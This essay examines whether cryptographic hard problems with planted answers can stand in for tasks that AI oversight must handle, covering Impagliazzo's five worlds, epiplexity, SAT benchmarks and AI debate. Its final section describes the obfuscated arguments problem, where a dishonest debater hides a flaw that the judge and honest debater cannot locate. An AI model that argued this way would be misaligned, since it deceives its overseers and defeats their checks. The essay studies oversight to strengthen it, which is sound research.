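# Whether Cryptographic Hardness Resembles the Hardness of Tasks That AI Oversight Must Handle

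## Hard problems with known answers, and why oversight research wants them

Cryptographic hardness is the kind of difficulty that keeps secrets safe. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from their product can take longer than anyone can wait, and much of modern encryption relies on this gap or others like it. Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how to judge or train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. The two fields developed separately, but they are connected because researchers who test oversight methods need problems that are too hard for people but whose answers the researchers know, and cryptographers can produce millions of such problems. It is much less clear that a code-breaking problem is hard in the same way as a hard task in science, strategy or code review, and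 few authors have addressed the question directly.

### Supervision without an answer key

Developers train language models largely on human judgement. People write sample answers, or read two answers and mark the better one, and training pushes the model toward what they preferred. This works as long as the people can tell good answers from bad ones. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, reduced the problem to sorting answers into right and wrong without access to the true labels. For example, there is a true label for whether a statement is correct, or whether a person came to harm somewhere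 in a long record of an AI agent's actions, but nobody can look it up.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) singles out "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If every judge leans the same way, hiring more judges does not cancel the error. The paper's main example is combining many research papers, all with overlapping assumptions, into one estimate of whether the next AI model is safe. Its historical parallel is nineteenth-century physicists' wide acceptance, without supporting evidence, that light travels through an invisible "aether".

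One response is to strengthen the judge by having AI systems criticize each other's work, argue opposite sides of a question, or break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that such methods usually rely on some feature of the problem, typically that it splits into parts or that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented use of these methods in production at frontier laboratories so far.

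The other response is easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trained only on easy problems with reliable labels improves on hard problems. Researchers hope that a model that learns to answer correctly where people can check will also answer correctly where they cannot. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes this setting, in which the hard tasks have no labels, from the weak-to-strong setting, in which the labels exist but are unreliable. Tests on ordinary question sets have given encouraging results, though not under every condition.

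### The trouble with testing it

A laboratory that trains a model on easy problems may want to know whether the model has become more reliable on problems beyond human ability. Bowkis and colleagues observe that if nobody can evaluate performance on those harder problems, nobody can directly measure generalization to them either.

Experimenters have worked around this by using tasks within human ability. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which specialists succeed while unaided non-specialists and current models fail, so that the specialists could supply the correct answers. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, describes a model with half a billion parameters teaching one with four billion. The score is the share of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's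 best possible performance that the training closes, and researchers need correct labels to calculate that best performance. Other experiments use questions with reliable labels but withhold the labels for the hard ones until the test. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) lists as a limitation that such tests cover only questions people have already labeled reliably. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also scored their methods against true labels and noted that no such labels would exist for a real task beyond human capability.

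All these designs need someone who already knows the answer. Leike objected to the expert-marked designs because, past some level of difficulty, there are no experts left to pay for better labels. Existing labels may also be for the wrong tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, an Anthropic researcher reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much effort in 2025, and guesses that the fuzzy tasks with labels are ones on which reasoning does not help.

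Bowkis and colleagues conclude that most of the research they want requires a substitute task with a known ground truth. They propose using either tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or research problems that scientists solved only after the model's training data ends. Cryptography offers a third candidate, the planted instance, in which the setter generates a problem together with its answer, so only the setter knows the answer. The setter need not be cleverer than the solver, or able to solve the problem at all.

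Oversight researchers already do something similar on a small scale. Leike described "tampers", in which someone takes work of unknown quality and deliberately inserts a flaw. The altered version is very probably worse than the original, so the two versions form a labeled pair.

### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) uses a joke to explain when planting is possible. It builds on the old story in which a schoolteacher told a class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss gave the sum at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with revenge and wants to humiliate Gauss in front of the class with a problem that Gauss cannot solve. To complete the humiliation, Grouse must then present the answer, and the class must be able to see that it is right. That restricts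 Grouse to problems with short, easily checked solutions, which computer scientists call NP. They write P for the problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, where "efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The question of whether P equals NP concerns worst-case hardness, which is not enough for Grouse because the hard instances may be a few that nobody ever meets. Average-case hardness is a property of a problem type together with a rule for drawing instances at random. The type is easy on average if, for any failure rate δ, some algorithm solves all but a fraction δ of the instances in time polynomial in their size and in 1/δ, and hard on average otherwise.

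Grouse also needs a one-way function, which is a function f that is efficient to compute but hard to reverse. Given only f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Nobody has proved which of these things exist, so Impagliazzo described five possible worlds and worked out how Grouse would fare in each.

| World | What holds there | What Grouse can do |
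|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or near enough | Nothing. Gauss turns the method of checking an answer into a method of finding it |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard | Spend a week finding a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but there are no one-way functions | Stump Gauss, and be equally stumped |
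| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Stump Gauss and then show the class the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | The same, and also settle on the problem with a favorite pupil by talking in front of Gauss |

Pessiland has problems that are hard on average, but they are useless to Grouse. Any procedure for generating a problem with its answer starts from random bits, and the function from those bits to the problem is efficient to compute. In Pessiland, every such function is easy to reverse on almost all its outputs. Gauss can therefore find random bits that would have produced the problem, run Grouse's procedure on them, and read off an answer. So planting hard problems requires a one-way function. A one-way function f is also enough, because Grouse can pick x at random, compute y = f(x), and ask the class for any input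 that f maps to y. The hard problems with known answers that an oversight experimenter would want can therefore be generated only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania.

When Impagliazzo's paper was written, all known methods for the conversation with the favorite pupil involved trapdoors, which are pieces of secret information that make an otherwise hard instance easy for whoever holds them. With a trapdoor, Grouse could arrange for every pupil except Gauss to solve the day's problem.

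Yuval Ishai of the Technion said in Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* that most cryptographers believe the real world is Minicrypt or Cryptomania, though they did not expect a proof soon.

### How a planted answer can show

A problem built around a chosen answer can still be easy to solve. *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) gives an example using 3SAT, in which the solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names three variables, some of them perhaps negated, and at least one of its three entries must be true. The natural way to plant an answer is to fix a secret assignment, then repeatedly choose three variables at random and write a clause that the assignment satisfies. Of the eight ways to place negations on three variables, the secret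 assignment satisfies seven. If a variable is true in that assignment, four of those seven use it plain and three use it negated, so true variables tend to appear more often in plain form. With n variables, setting each one according to the form in which it appears most often recovers the whole secret with high probability once the number of clauses passes a constant multiple of n ln n.

The setter can balance those counts by also requiring at least one false entry in each clause. The solver then counts pairs of variables instead, and succeeds again once there are on the order of n² ln n clauses. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, by Jia, Moore and Strain, reports on a later generator that hid the secret assignment together with its exact opposite. The resulting puzzles seemed as hard as unplanted ones for programs that search systematically, but WalkSAT,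 which makes local repairs to a random guess, solved them in polynomial time.

A setter could avoid all this by writing problems first and solving them afterward with a strong program, but the test could then include only problems that the program can solve. For example, the generator for *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of combinatorial puzzles for language models, gives a reference solver an hour per puzzle and drops any that remain unsolved. An experiment above the solver's ability would need the dropped puzzles.

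Planting also changes which problems appear. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (1999) recounts that Osamu Watanabe showed that, for some search problems in NP, no efficient generator can produce solved instances with a distribution resembling the one of interest, unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are distinct are equal. Leike raised a practical version of this problem when he warned about tampers, since it is difficult to make inserted flaws look like natural ones.

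### Three families

Cryptographers have better generators than these, tested by decades of attempted code-breaking. Each one produces a family of instances, and a parameter such as key length sets their difficulty.

The oldest of the three families here consists of products of two secret primes. The setter draws two primes at random, each n binary digits long, and publishes their product. The primes are the hidden answer, which the setter knows from having drawn them. With n = 8, the product might be 52,961, and a person with a calculator can find 211 × 251 in fewer than fifty trial divisions by primes. Increasing n by one roughly doubles that kind of search. Better methods exist, but the best one known for large numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, still takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. The primes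 in each instance are normally drawn independently of those in any other.

The second family is learning with errors, in which the solver must recover a secret from noisy linear equations. The setter picks a secret list of n whole numbers and a modulus, and keeps only remainders after division by the modulus. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and the modulus is 17. The sum 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 is 47, which leaves remainder 13. The setter adds a small random error, here 1, publishes the coefficients 4 and 7 with the result 14, and repeats this with new coefficients and new errors. Anyone could find the secret from n independent error-free equations by the elimination method taught in school, but elimination also combines the errors, which grow until they hide the secret. Difficulty rises mainly with n, and also depends on the modulus and the size of the errors. To check a proposed secret, one substitutes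 it into the equations and sees whether only small errors remain. All the equations depend on the same secret, and a solver can collect as many labeled examples of it as the setter will release.

Hash preimages follow Grouse's recipe most closely. A hash function is a public program that turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The setter picks a long random input, hashes it, and publishes the first k bits of the result. The solver must find any input whose hash begins with those bits. Checking an answer takes one run of the program. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of guesses, so the setter can adjust the difficulty finely and predictably by changing k.

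### What "structureless" means

These families are attractive because they seem to have no shortcut, meaning a method that solves their instances with much less computation than generic search. Factoring does have a shortcut, the number field sieve, so it is more useful to define structurelessness relative to a solver. A family is structureless for a given solver if it has no shortcut that the solver can find or use within a stated budget of computation and data. Products of two 8-bit primes are not structureless for any solver. At commercial key lengths, the sieve needs far more computation than an ordinary research budget allows, so the family may be structureless for a solver with that budget. It would not be structureless for a large enough quantum computer, which could use the efficient factoring method Peter Shor found in 1994, and it never is for someone who holds the trapdoor. The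 doubly planted 3SAT puzzles show the same dependence on the solver on a small scale, since one kind of program gets stuck on them and another solves them quickly.

Complexity theorists also use "structure" in a different sense. Barak (2013), in *Structure vs Combinatorics in Computational Complexity*, contrasts unstructured problems, which tend to be either very easy or very hard, with structured ones, which are often algebraic and permit some clever, specialized algorithm. In the blog version, Barak says he knows of no good way to formalize this division. Factoring is highly structured in this sense. So are the lattice problems related to learning with errors, while one-way functions in general seem to need little structure, as the thesis *Structure vs. hardness through the obfuscation lens* explains. The algebra that makes public-key encryption possible also gives reason to doubt that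 it is hard to break. A problem family can therefore be highly structured in Barak's sense even if no solver that an experimenter is likely to test can exploit that structure.

Almost every claim that a family is structureless is a conjecture. One-way functions can exist only if P and NP differ, so a general proof that any of the three families is hard would also settle that question. Impagliazzo wrote that there is no theoretical reason factoring should be intractable, and that confidence in its hardness rests on the failure of more than twenty years of research to find a good method. Those years had still produced much faster algorithms, and the earliest guess at a safe key length had already proved too short. Later attackers, some of them using AI, have continued to challenge such guesses.

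Hardness can be proved for an ideal random function, which assigns each input a k-bit output by k fresh coin tosses. No short program computes such a function, but an experimenter can imitate one exactly by tossing coins for each new input the solver asks about and recording the results. The solver is given a k-bit target and looks for an input that produces it, querying any inputs it chooses. Each new query matches the target with probability 1/2^k, whatever the earlier replies were, so q queries succeed with probability at most q/2^k. With a 40-bit target and a billion queries, that is about one chance in 1,100. If the setter made the target by hashing a secret m-bit input, the solver might also query the secret itself, which adds about q/2^m to the probability of success. This addition hardly matters when the secret is much longer than the target.

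The bound holds however much the solver computes between queries, and any input-output pairs it saw in training count toward q. A quantum computer that can query many inputs in superposition does better, but its success probability is on the order of q²/2^k, which is still tiny for large k. Abadi and colleagues note that access to such a random function is enough for hard solved instances to exist. The proof does not extend to SHA-256, which is a short public program. Cryptographers conjecture that its outputs on secret inputs are pseudorandom, meaning that they look random to any solver within a stated budget.

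### Two uses for such problems

The more ambitious of two possible uses for planted cryptographic problems is as stand-ins for the real tasks of oversight. Nobody can solve these problems without the key, but the setter has it and can check the answers. A method that improved a model's answers to them would therefore seem to work on tasks whose answers specialists cannot check. But in science or code review, a compact idea may make many hard tasks much easier, and a model may be able to learn such ideas from easy examples. If an ideal random function contains no such idea to learn, a method's failure on it may be weak evidence about whether the method would work on scientific research or code.

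The more modest purpose is to use these problems as negative controls. A negative control is a test condition in which the effect should be absent, so seeing the effect reveals a fault in the experiment, as a blank sample in a chemistry laboratory reveals a dirty flask. The problems are good negative controls if training on easy examples should fail to help with hard ones, so the lack of anything to learn is an advantage. Suppose a model practiced on 10-bit hash targets, then solved 60-bit targets with fresh secrets far more often than its number of guesses allows. The experimenter would first look for a leaked answer, a repeated secret or a bug in the marking script.

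## The view that structureless problems are poor stand-ins for real tasks

Practice on easy problems helps with hard ones only if it teaches something that makes the hard ones easier. A medical student who has diagnosed a hundred ordinary fevers has learned how infections behave, and some of that knowledge helps in diagnosing a strange fever. Someone who has found inputs for a hundred 10-bit hash targets has learned to guess and check, and still has to do that at 60 bits. On one view, most hard tasks in science, strategy and code review resemble diagnosing fevers, so a training method's failure on hash targets is no reason to expect it to fail on those tasks.

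The case for this view draws on research done for other purposes, mainly on choosing training data for language models and on programs that solve logic puzzles.

### The argument in premises

One can reconstruct the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on easy problems improves a model's answers to hard ones only by teaching it something that also works on the hard ones.
2. In a structureless family, the model can find nothing within its budget that makes hard instances much cheaper than generic search.
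3. Most of the difficulty in the tasks that oversight must handle comes from structure that a model of realistic size could learn.
4. A useful part of that structure also appears in easy tasks, for which people can supply reliable labels.
5. So a method can fail on every structureless family and still work on real tasks.

The first premise is close to a definition, although what carries over from easy problems to harder ones may be modest. For example, a model might learn from easy hash targets to use all its allowed guesses instead of giving up early, which would raise its score a little on harder targets. The second premise follows from the meaning of "structureless", but whether a particular family of problems is structureless is usually a conjecture. The third and fourth premises are empirical, and most of the disagreement is about them.

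The first two premises imply that failure on a structureless family is almost no evidence about the method. Suppose an experimenter thinks a new method has an even chance of working on real research tasks. She tests it on a 60-bit hash target, allowing the model about a billion guesses. The chance of success is about one in a billion whether or not the method works on research tasks. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies her prior odds by the probability of failing if the method works, divided by the probability of failing if it doesn't. That ratio is almost exactly 1, so she should still think the odds are even.

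Premises 3 and 4 address a different worry, that real tasks might be structureless too. If they were, the method would fail on them for the same reason it fails on hashes, and the hash result would have been an accurate forecast even though it was an uninformative test.

### Separating structure from noise

Premise 3 needs some way to tell learnable structure from noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer one that takes the solver's computing budget into account. They start from the idea of sending data as a two-part message. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The second part is the actual data, in a code that uses few bits for whatever P makes likely. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. The average length of the whole message is

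|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the random data, and E stands for the average over X.

Finzi and colleagues admit only programs that can do two things within a time limit T: compute the probability of any given string, and draw a random sample. Let P* be the admissible program that makes the whole message shortest, or the shortest such program if there is a tie. The two parts of its message then define two quantities:

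- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the amount of structure that a solver with time limit T can use.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the amount that stays unpredictable to such a solver.

All sequences of a million fair coin tosses are equally likely, so no program can describe them better on average than a few lines that assign them all the same probability. The data part of the description then takes the full million bits. The epiplexity is a small constant, and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A string that alternates 0 and 1 also has low epiplexity, because a few lines describe it completely, but it has almost no entropy. Low epiplexity can therefore mean either that data are trivial to predict or that they are impossible to predict.

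A pseudorandom generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. In classical information theory, the output contains at most 256 bits of information, because the seed determines all of it. With unlimited time, a short program could run the generator on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and tabulate the results, and the data part would shrink to about 256 bits. The time limit rules this out. The program can quickly run the generator once, but that only draws a sample. To compute the probability of a given string, it would have to determine which seeds produce that string.

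Finzi and colleagues prove that no other efficient program does much better than treating the output as coin tosses. Suppose a program gave certain n-bit strings at least 2^t times the probability that coin tossing gives them. Probabilities add up to 1, so there can be at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 1/2^t. Running the program is a quick test of whether a string is one of them. The generator's output therefore passes this test with probability at most 1/2^t + ε, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test can have in telling the output from random strings. Summing these bounds for t from 1 to n shows that the program saves at most about 1 + nε bits out of n on average. For a good generator ε is negligible, so a longer program adds more bits in length than it saves. The epiplexity is at most c + nε for some constant c,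 nearly the same as for coin tosses.

Suppose the data are ten million characters of English in an alphabet of 96 symbols. The figures here are invented, but their proportions are plausible. Encoding all symbols alike takes about 6.6 bits per character, or 66 million bits. A 2,000-bit program that stores the frequency of each letter might reduce this to 4.5 bits per character, or about 45 million bits in total. A five-million-bit program that captures spelling, grammar and common knowledge might need only two bits per character, which makes 20 million bits for the text and 25 million with the program included. If no program within the time limit gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is five million bits and the time-bounded entropy is 20 million. With only 100,000 characters, the large program would add more bits than it saved, and the letter-frequency program would give the smallest total.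 More data can therefore justify learning more structure, and Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to grow in general with the size of the data set.

Solving a cryptographic problem means recovering an input from an output, and the paper has a separate theorem about this for one-way functions in which each output comes from exactly one input. Predicting the output from the input takes a constant number of bits, while predicting an n-bit input from its output takes more than c log n bits for any constant c, once n is large enough, because an efficient solver's chance of naming the right input is below 1/n^c. This guarantee is weaker than the one for pseudorandom output, since a one-way function can reveal much of its input and still be hard to reverse completely.

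The formal definition may also count data as structured when many instances depend on one hidden key that no efficient learner could extract from examples. Finzi and colleagues take the best program that runs fast enough, without counting the work of finding it, and a program with the key written into it can be short and fast. Their proof that epiplexity can grow without limit uses data of this kind. If each instance has its own secret, there is no common key to write in. The paper's practical estimates do count the computation spent on training, which makes them a better guide to what a model can learn.

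### Measurements

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate program length from the course of training. Their simplest estimate is the area between the network's prediction error curve and the curve's final level. This area is small for random data, where the error never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls at once. It is larger for data with much to learn, where the error keeps falling for a long time. A stricter method, usually two to ten times slower, counts the information needed to guide a student network with examples from a teacher network. The two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

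One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors, which allows 256 rules. The networks took a row of 64 cells as input and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic, and the networks learned it almost immediately. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the error kept falling during training, and the data had high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of compute to run, so the simplicity of a program doesn't indicate how much there is to learn from its output.

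The researchers also compared web text, chess games and small images, allowing 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, and over 99 percent of the information in the images was random. For larger data sets, the paper gives a formula based on published laws for how prediction error falls with scale. In the limit of very large networks, the formula yields roughly 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and about 5 billion for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. Even in text, structure is only about 3 percent of the total information.

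The chess experiment bears more directly on whether structureless problems can stand in for real tasks, because it compares an easy direction with a hard one. Some networks read the moves of a game and then its final position, which is simple to work out from the moves. Others read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task left a larger prediction error but also had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks from the second group matched the others on chess puzzles and did significantly better at judging which side had the better position. Reversing a chess game is hard, but networks can learn something useful from trying. Networks trained on eight steps of rule 30, which mathematicians believe to be a one-way function, reached the best possible prediction in the forward direction but kept falling short of it in reverse.

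These results support premise 3 in a general way, since a network can learn a great deal from ordinary data and almost nothing from pseudorandom data. Premise 4 also requires that the structure be useful elsewhere, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee this for any particular task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, called the link between epiplexity and better generalization "largely untested". Su and colleagues trained a separate small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks, though with only five data points (p = 0.05). They then chose training data to increase epiplexity. At 1.3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy to 43.3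 percent, compared with 42.2 percent without selection and 42.8 percent with the best earlier method.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on the output of artificial programs before ordinary text. Models trained on programs with higher epiplexity tended to predict the text better (epiplexity had a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error). How hard the programs' output was to predict at the end of training was almost uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was worse at ranking similar programs. In two of three automated searches for good training programs, the final program gave better results than an earlier candidate with higher epiplexity.

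There is moderate evidence that structure carries over between tasks, all of it from small models and ordinary benchmarks. These studies also don't measure quite what premise 3 asserts, because epiplexity is a property of a whole body of data and the premise is about why particular tasks are hard. A library of mathematics could be full of learnable structure and still contain some questions that only blind search would answer.

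Mathematics illustrates how structure might account for difficulty. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers all the theorems that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. A short program could list every possible string and keep the ones Lean approves, so with unlimited time the theorems would have little structure. The post predicts that with limited time, a longer program would do better by storing the patterns that recur across mathematics. If that is right, much of what makes mathematics hard for a beginner is structure that an expert has already learned. The example doesn't show how much of the difficulty of an unsolved problem is of this kind.

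### A precedent from satisfiability

Researchers who write programs for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, faced a similar problem with their benchmarks. SAT is the general form of 3SAT, with clauses of any length. Engineers use it to check, for example, whether a chip design can reach a faulty state. Researchers can also generate formulas at random, and the hardest random 3SAT formulas have about 4.25 clauses per variable. As the ratio rises past that point, large random formulas go from nearly always having a solution to nearly always having none.

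*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) reports that solvers handle many very large industrial formulas efficiently but fail on most random formulas at much smaller sizes. The random formulas on which the researchers ran one well-known solver to completion had 300 variables, while some families in their industrial collection averaged over 100,000 variables and clauses combined. However, the competitions also included a few industrial formulas that no solver had solved.

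Random formulas are hard partly because of how modern solvers work. The dominant type of solver guesses values until a clause fails, works out which guesses caused the conflict, and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. If the formula has no solution, the added clauses form a proof of this in a simple logical system called resolution, so the solver needs at least as many steps as the shortest such proof. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, cite an earlier result that random unsatisfiable formulas in a certain range of clause densities almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. Solvers of this type therefore need exponentially many steps on almost all such formulas, however they choose their guesses.

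One proposed explanation for why industrial formulas are easier is community structure. A formula can be drawn as a graph with a point for each variable and a connection between any two variables that share a clause. In a formula with strong community structure, the points fall into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. Researchers measure this by modularity, the share of connections that lie within groups minus the share expected if the same points had connected at random. Ansótegui and colleagues calculated it for random formulas and for 300 industrial ones from the 2013 SAT competition.

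| Formulas | Modularity |
|---|---|
| Random 3SAT at 4.25 clauses per variable, 10,000 variables | 0.17 |
| The same, one million variables | 0.15 |
| Hardware checking (an IBM collection) | 0.97 |
| Scheduling | 0.89 |
| Planning | 0.87 |
| DES, a cipher | 0.95 |
| MD5, a hash function | 0.78 |
| SHA, a group of hash functions | 0.56 |
| VMPC, a cipher | 0.24 |

Another explanation is that many industrial formulas have a small backdoor, a set of variables that, once given values, lets a fast and simple procedure settle the whole formula. *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011) credits two groups with introducing the idea independently. A formula with a million variables and a backdoor of 20 has only 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations to try, instead of 2 to the power of a million. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reports that many real formulas have very small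 backdoors and that solvers tend to pick their next variable from them. Small backdoors are close to what premise 3 needs, since a solver that knows where to look can avoid most of the search.

Neither explanation is complete. Mull and colleagues show that high modularity alone cannot make a formula easy. They start with any hard formula, add clauses that connect every pair of its variables but are trivially satisfiable through one extra variable, and make many separate copies of the result. The copies form perfect communities, so modularity comes close to 1, but solving the collection is as hard as solving the original. They also prove that some randomly generated formulas with high modularity need exponentially long proofs. Estimating the size of backdoors, they note, takes so much computation that nobody knows whether the formulas studied are typical.

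A backdoor can also be small relative to the formula and still useless. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes a construction that pads a hard formula with trivial variables. If a formula with 1,000 variables were padded to a million, the original 1,000 would be a backdoor containing 0.1% of the variables. It would be easy to find but would still leave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try. Mull and colleagues think no single explanation is likely to cover all industrial formulas.

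Solver researchers drew a more practical conclusion about random benchmarks. Competitions put random and industrial formulas in separate tracks because solvers specialize in one or the other. Mull and colleagues note that clause-learning solvers do better on industrial formulas, while "look-ahead" solvers, which test the consequences of a choice before making it, do better on random ones. An engineer who picked a solver for industrial formulas by its results on random ones could therefore pick the wrong solver. Several researchers called for random generators that imitate industrial formulas better, and the high-modularity generator that Mull and colleagues studied was one response.

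This is the best historical support for the poor-stand-in view, because it shows that judging methods by structureless problems can lead to choosing the wrong one. But it bears more on premise 3 than on premise 4. The solvers did not train on easy formulas and then move to hard ones, so their success does not show that what helps on an easy industrial formula also helps on a hard one.

### Pseudorandom parts and larger budgets

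A defender of cryptographic stand-ins can reply that real tasks sometimes include cryptography. Of the 300 industrial formulas that Ansótegui and colleagues analyzed, 99 came from ciphers and hash functions. Most of these 99 had strong community structure, the kind of structure that supposedly sets real problems apart, and the DES formulas had more of it than the scheduling formulas did. Ordinary software also contains passwords, encrypted files and hashes. If a hard task has such a part, a model that learns from easy tasks may get only as far as the pseudorandom part.

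Premise 3 is also less stable than it looks, because what counts as structure depends on the observer and the observer's computing budget. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes this point about markets, where one learner may find usable patterns in data that are noise to another. Finzi and colleagues observed the same dependence in networks trained on rule 54, a cellular automaton. Networks with small budgets could not simulate the automaton for 64 steps, so they learned many approximate regularities, such as moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped abruptly. Likewise, a task that is noise to a human supervisor may be full of structure for the supervised model, and we may learn little about future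 models by testing today's.

The pseudorandom material is a problem only when the answer depends on it. A reviewer who finds a secret key in a public file has to notice that it should not be there, but does not have to predict its digits. More than 99 percent of the information in the small images was random to the networks, but recognizing a horse does not require the exact pixels. Premise 3 depends on how much of the random part a solver must get right, and measurements of whole data sets do not show this. People would have to examine it task by task, along with how difficulty is mixed and how much work it takes to check an answer.

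The dependence on budget is easier to handle. The argument only requires comparing real tasks with cryptographic ones for the same solver. The difference is very large at the budgets laboratories use, and it should usually widen as budgets grow. Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data. They regard the drop under rule 54 as unusual because it required the exact simulation to be feasible. The output of a good generator looks random until there is enough computation to break it.

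This reply works for tasks in which the pseudorandom part is incidental, but not for tasks whose answer lies in that part. For example, a program could contain a flaw that neither the AI that wrote it nor the AI that reviewed it could find. Premise 3 is false for such a task, and failure on a hash target might fairly predict failure on it.

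## The view that oversight does face needle-in-a-haystack problems

Researchers studying AI debate have encountered flaws of this kind, and their simplest example comes from cryptography. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a person judges who won. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim it thinks is false, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until it is small enough for the judge to check. If a million small steps support a conclusion and each round splits the disputed part into ten, the judge has to check only one step after six rounds.

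This kind of debate works only if the challenger can tell, in each round, which part of the argument contains the mistake. Some arguments contain a mistake that neither debater can find, even though both know it is there. If oversight is likely to encounter such arguments, that is a reason to think cryptographic hardness resembles at least one real problem in oversight.

### A false proof that a number is prime

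Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose error was very hard to locate. Such an argument has many steps, and only a few are wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

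Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that the company RSA published as a factoring challenge. The question for debate is whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test shows that it does, without finding the factors.

The number 52,961, which is 211 × 251, illustrates such a test. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. But 2^52,960 leaves remainder 34,156 when divided by 52,961, so 52,961 is not prime. The calculation takes fifteen squarings and a few doublings, and it does not reveal either factor. Some composite numbers pass this simple version, but the Miller–Rabin test adds a check that catches them with near certainty. For RSA-2048, the test takes about two thousand squarings, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

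A dishonest debater can still argue that 52,961 is prime by claiming that it has no factor in any of several ranges. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 230, so the debater can claim that there is no factor from 2 to 115 and none from 116 to 230. The second claim is false. If a challenger picks it, the debater splits it into two smaller claims, about 116 to 173 and 174 to 230, and after at most eight rounds the debate reaches the single number 211, which is a factor.

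With RSA-2048, the same procedure takes about a thousand rounds. A challenger who could reliably pick the false half in each round would end up factoring the number, so picking reliably is as hard as factoring. Guessing does not help, because a single wrong guess leads to a range where every remaining claim is true.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, which has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater says that one of these steps must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. The judge then has two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere. When the judge checks individual steps, those in the honest argument are always correct, but so are almost all of those in the dishonest one.

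Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would be a problem for debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. If capable opponents find no mistake in the proof, there probably is none, whereas their failure to find a factor in some range is very weak evidence that none exists there. A reader of the post asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest argument. This is a fair question, since the proof is short enough to fit in a textbook.

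So the factoring example reproduces only half of the problem, a dishonest argument with a hidden flaw. Debate fails only if the honest argument is also long and fragile, so that the judge cannot tell which of the two is sound.

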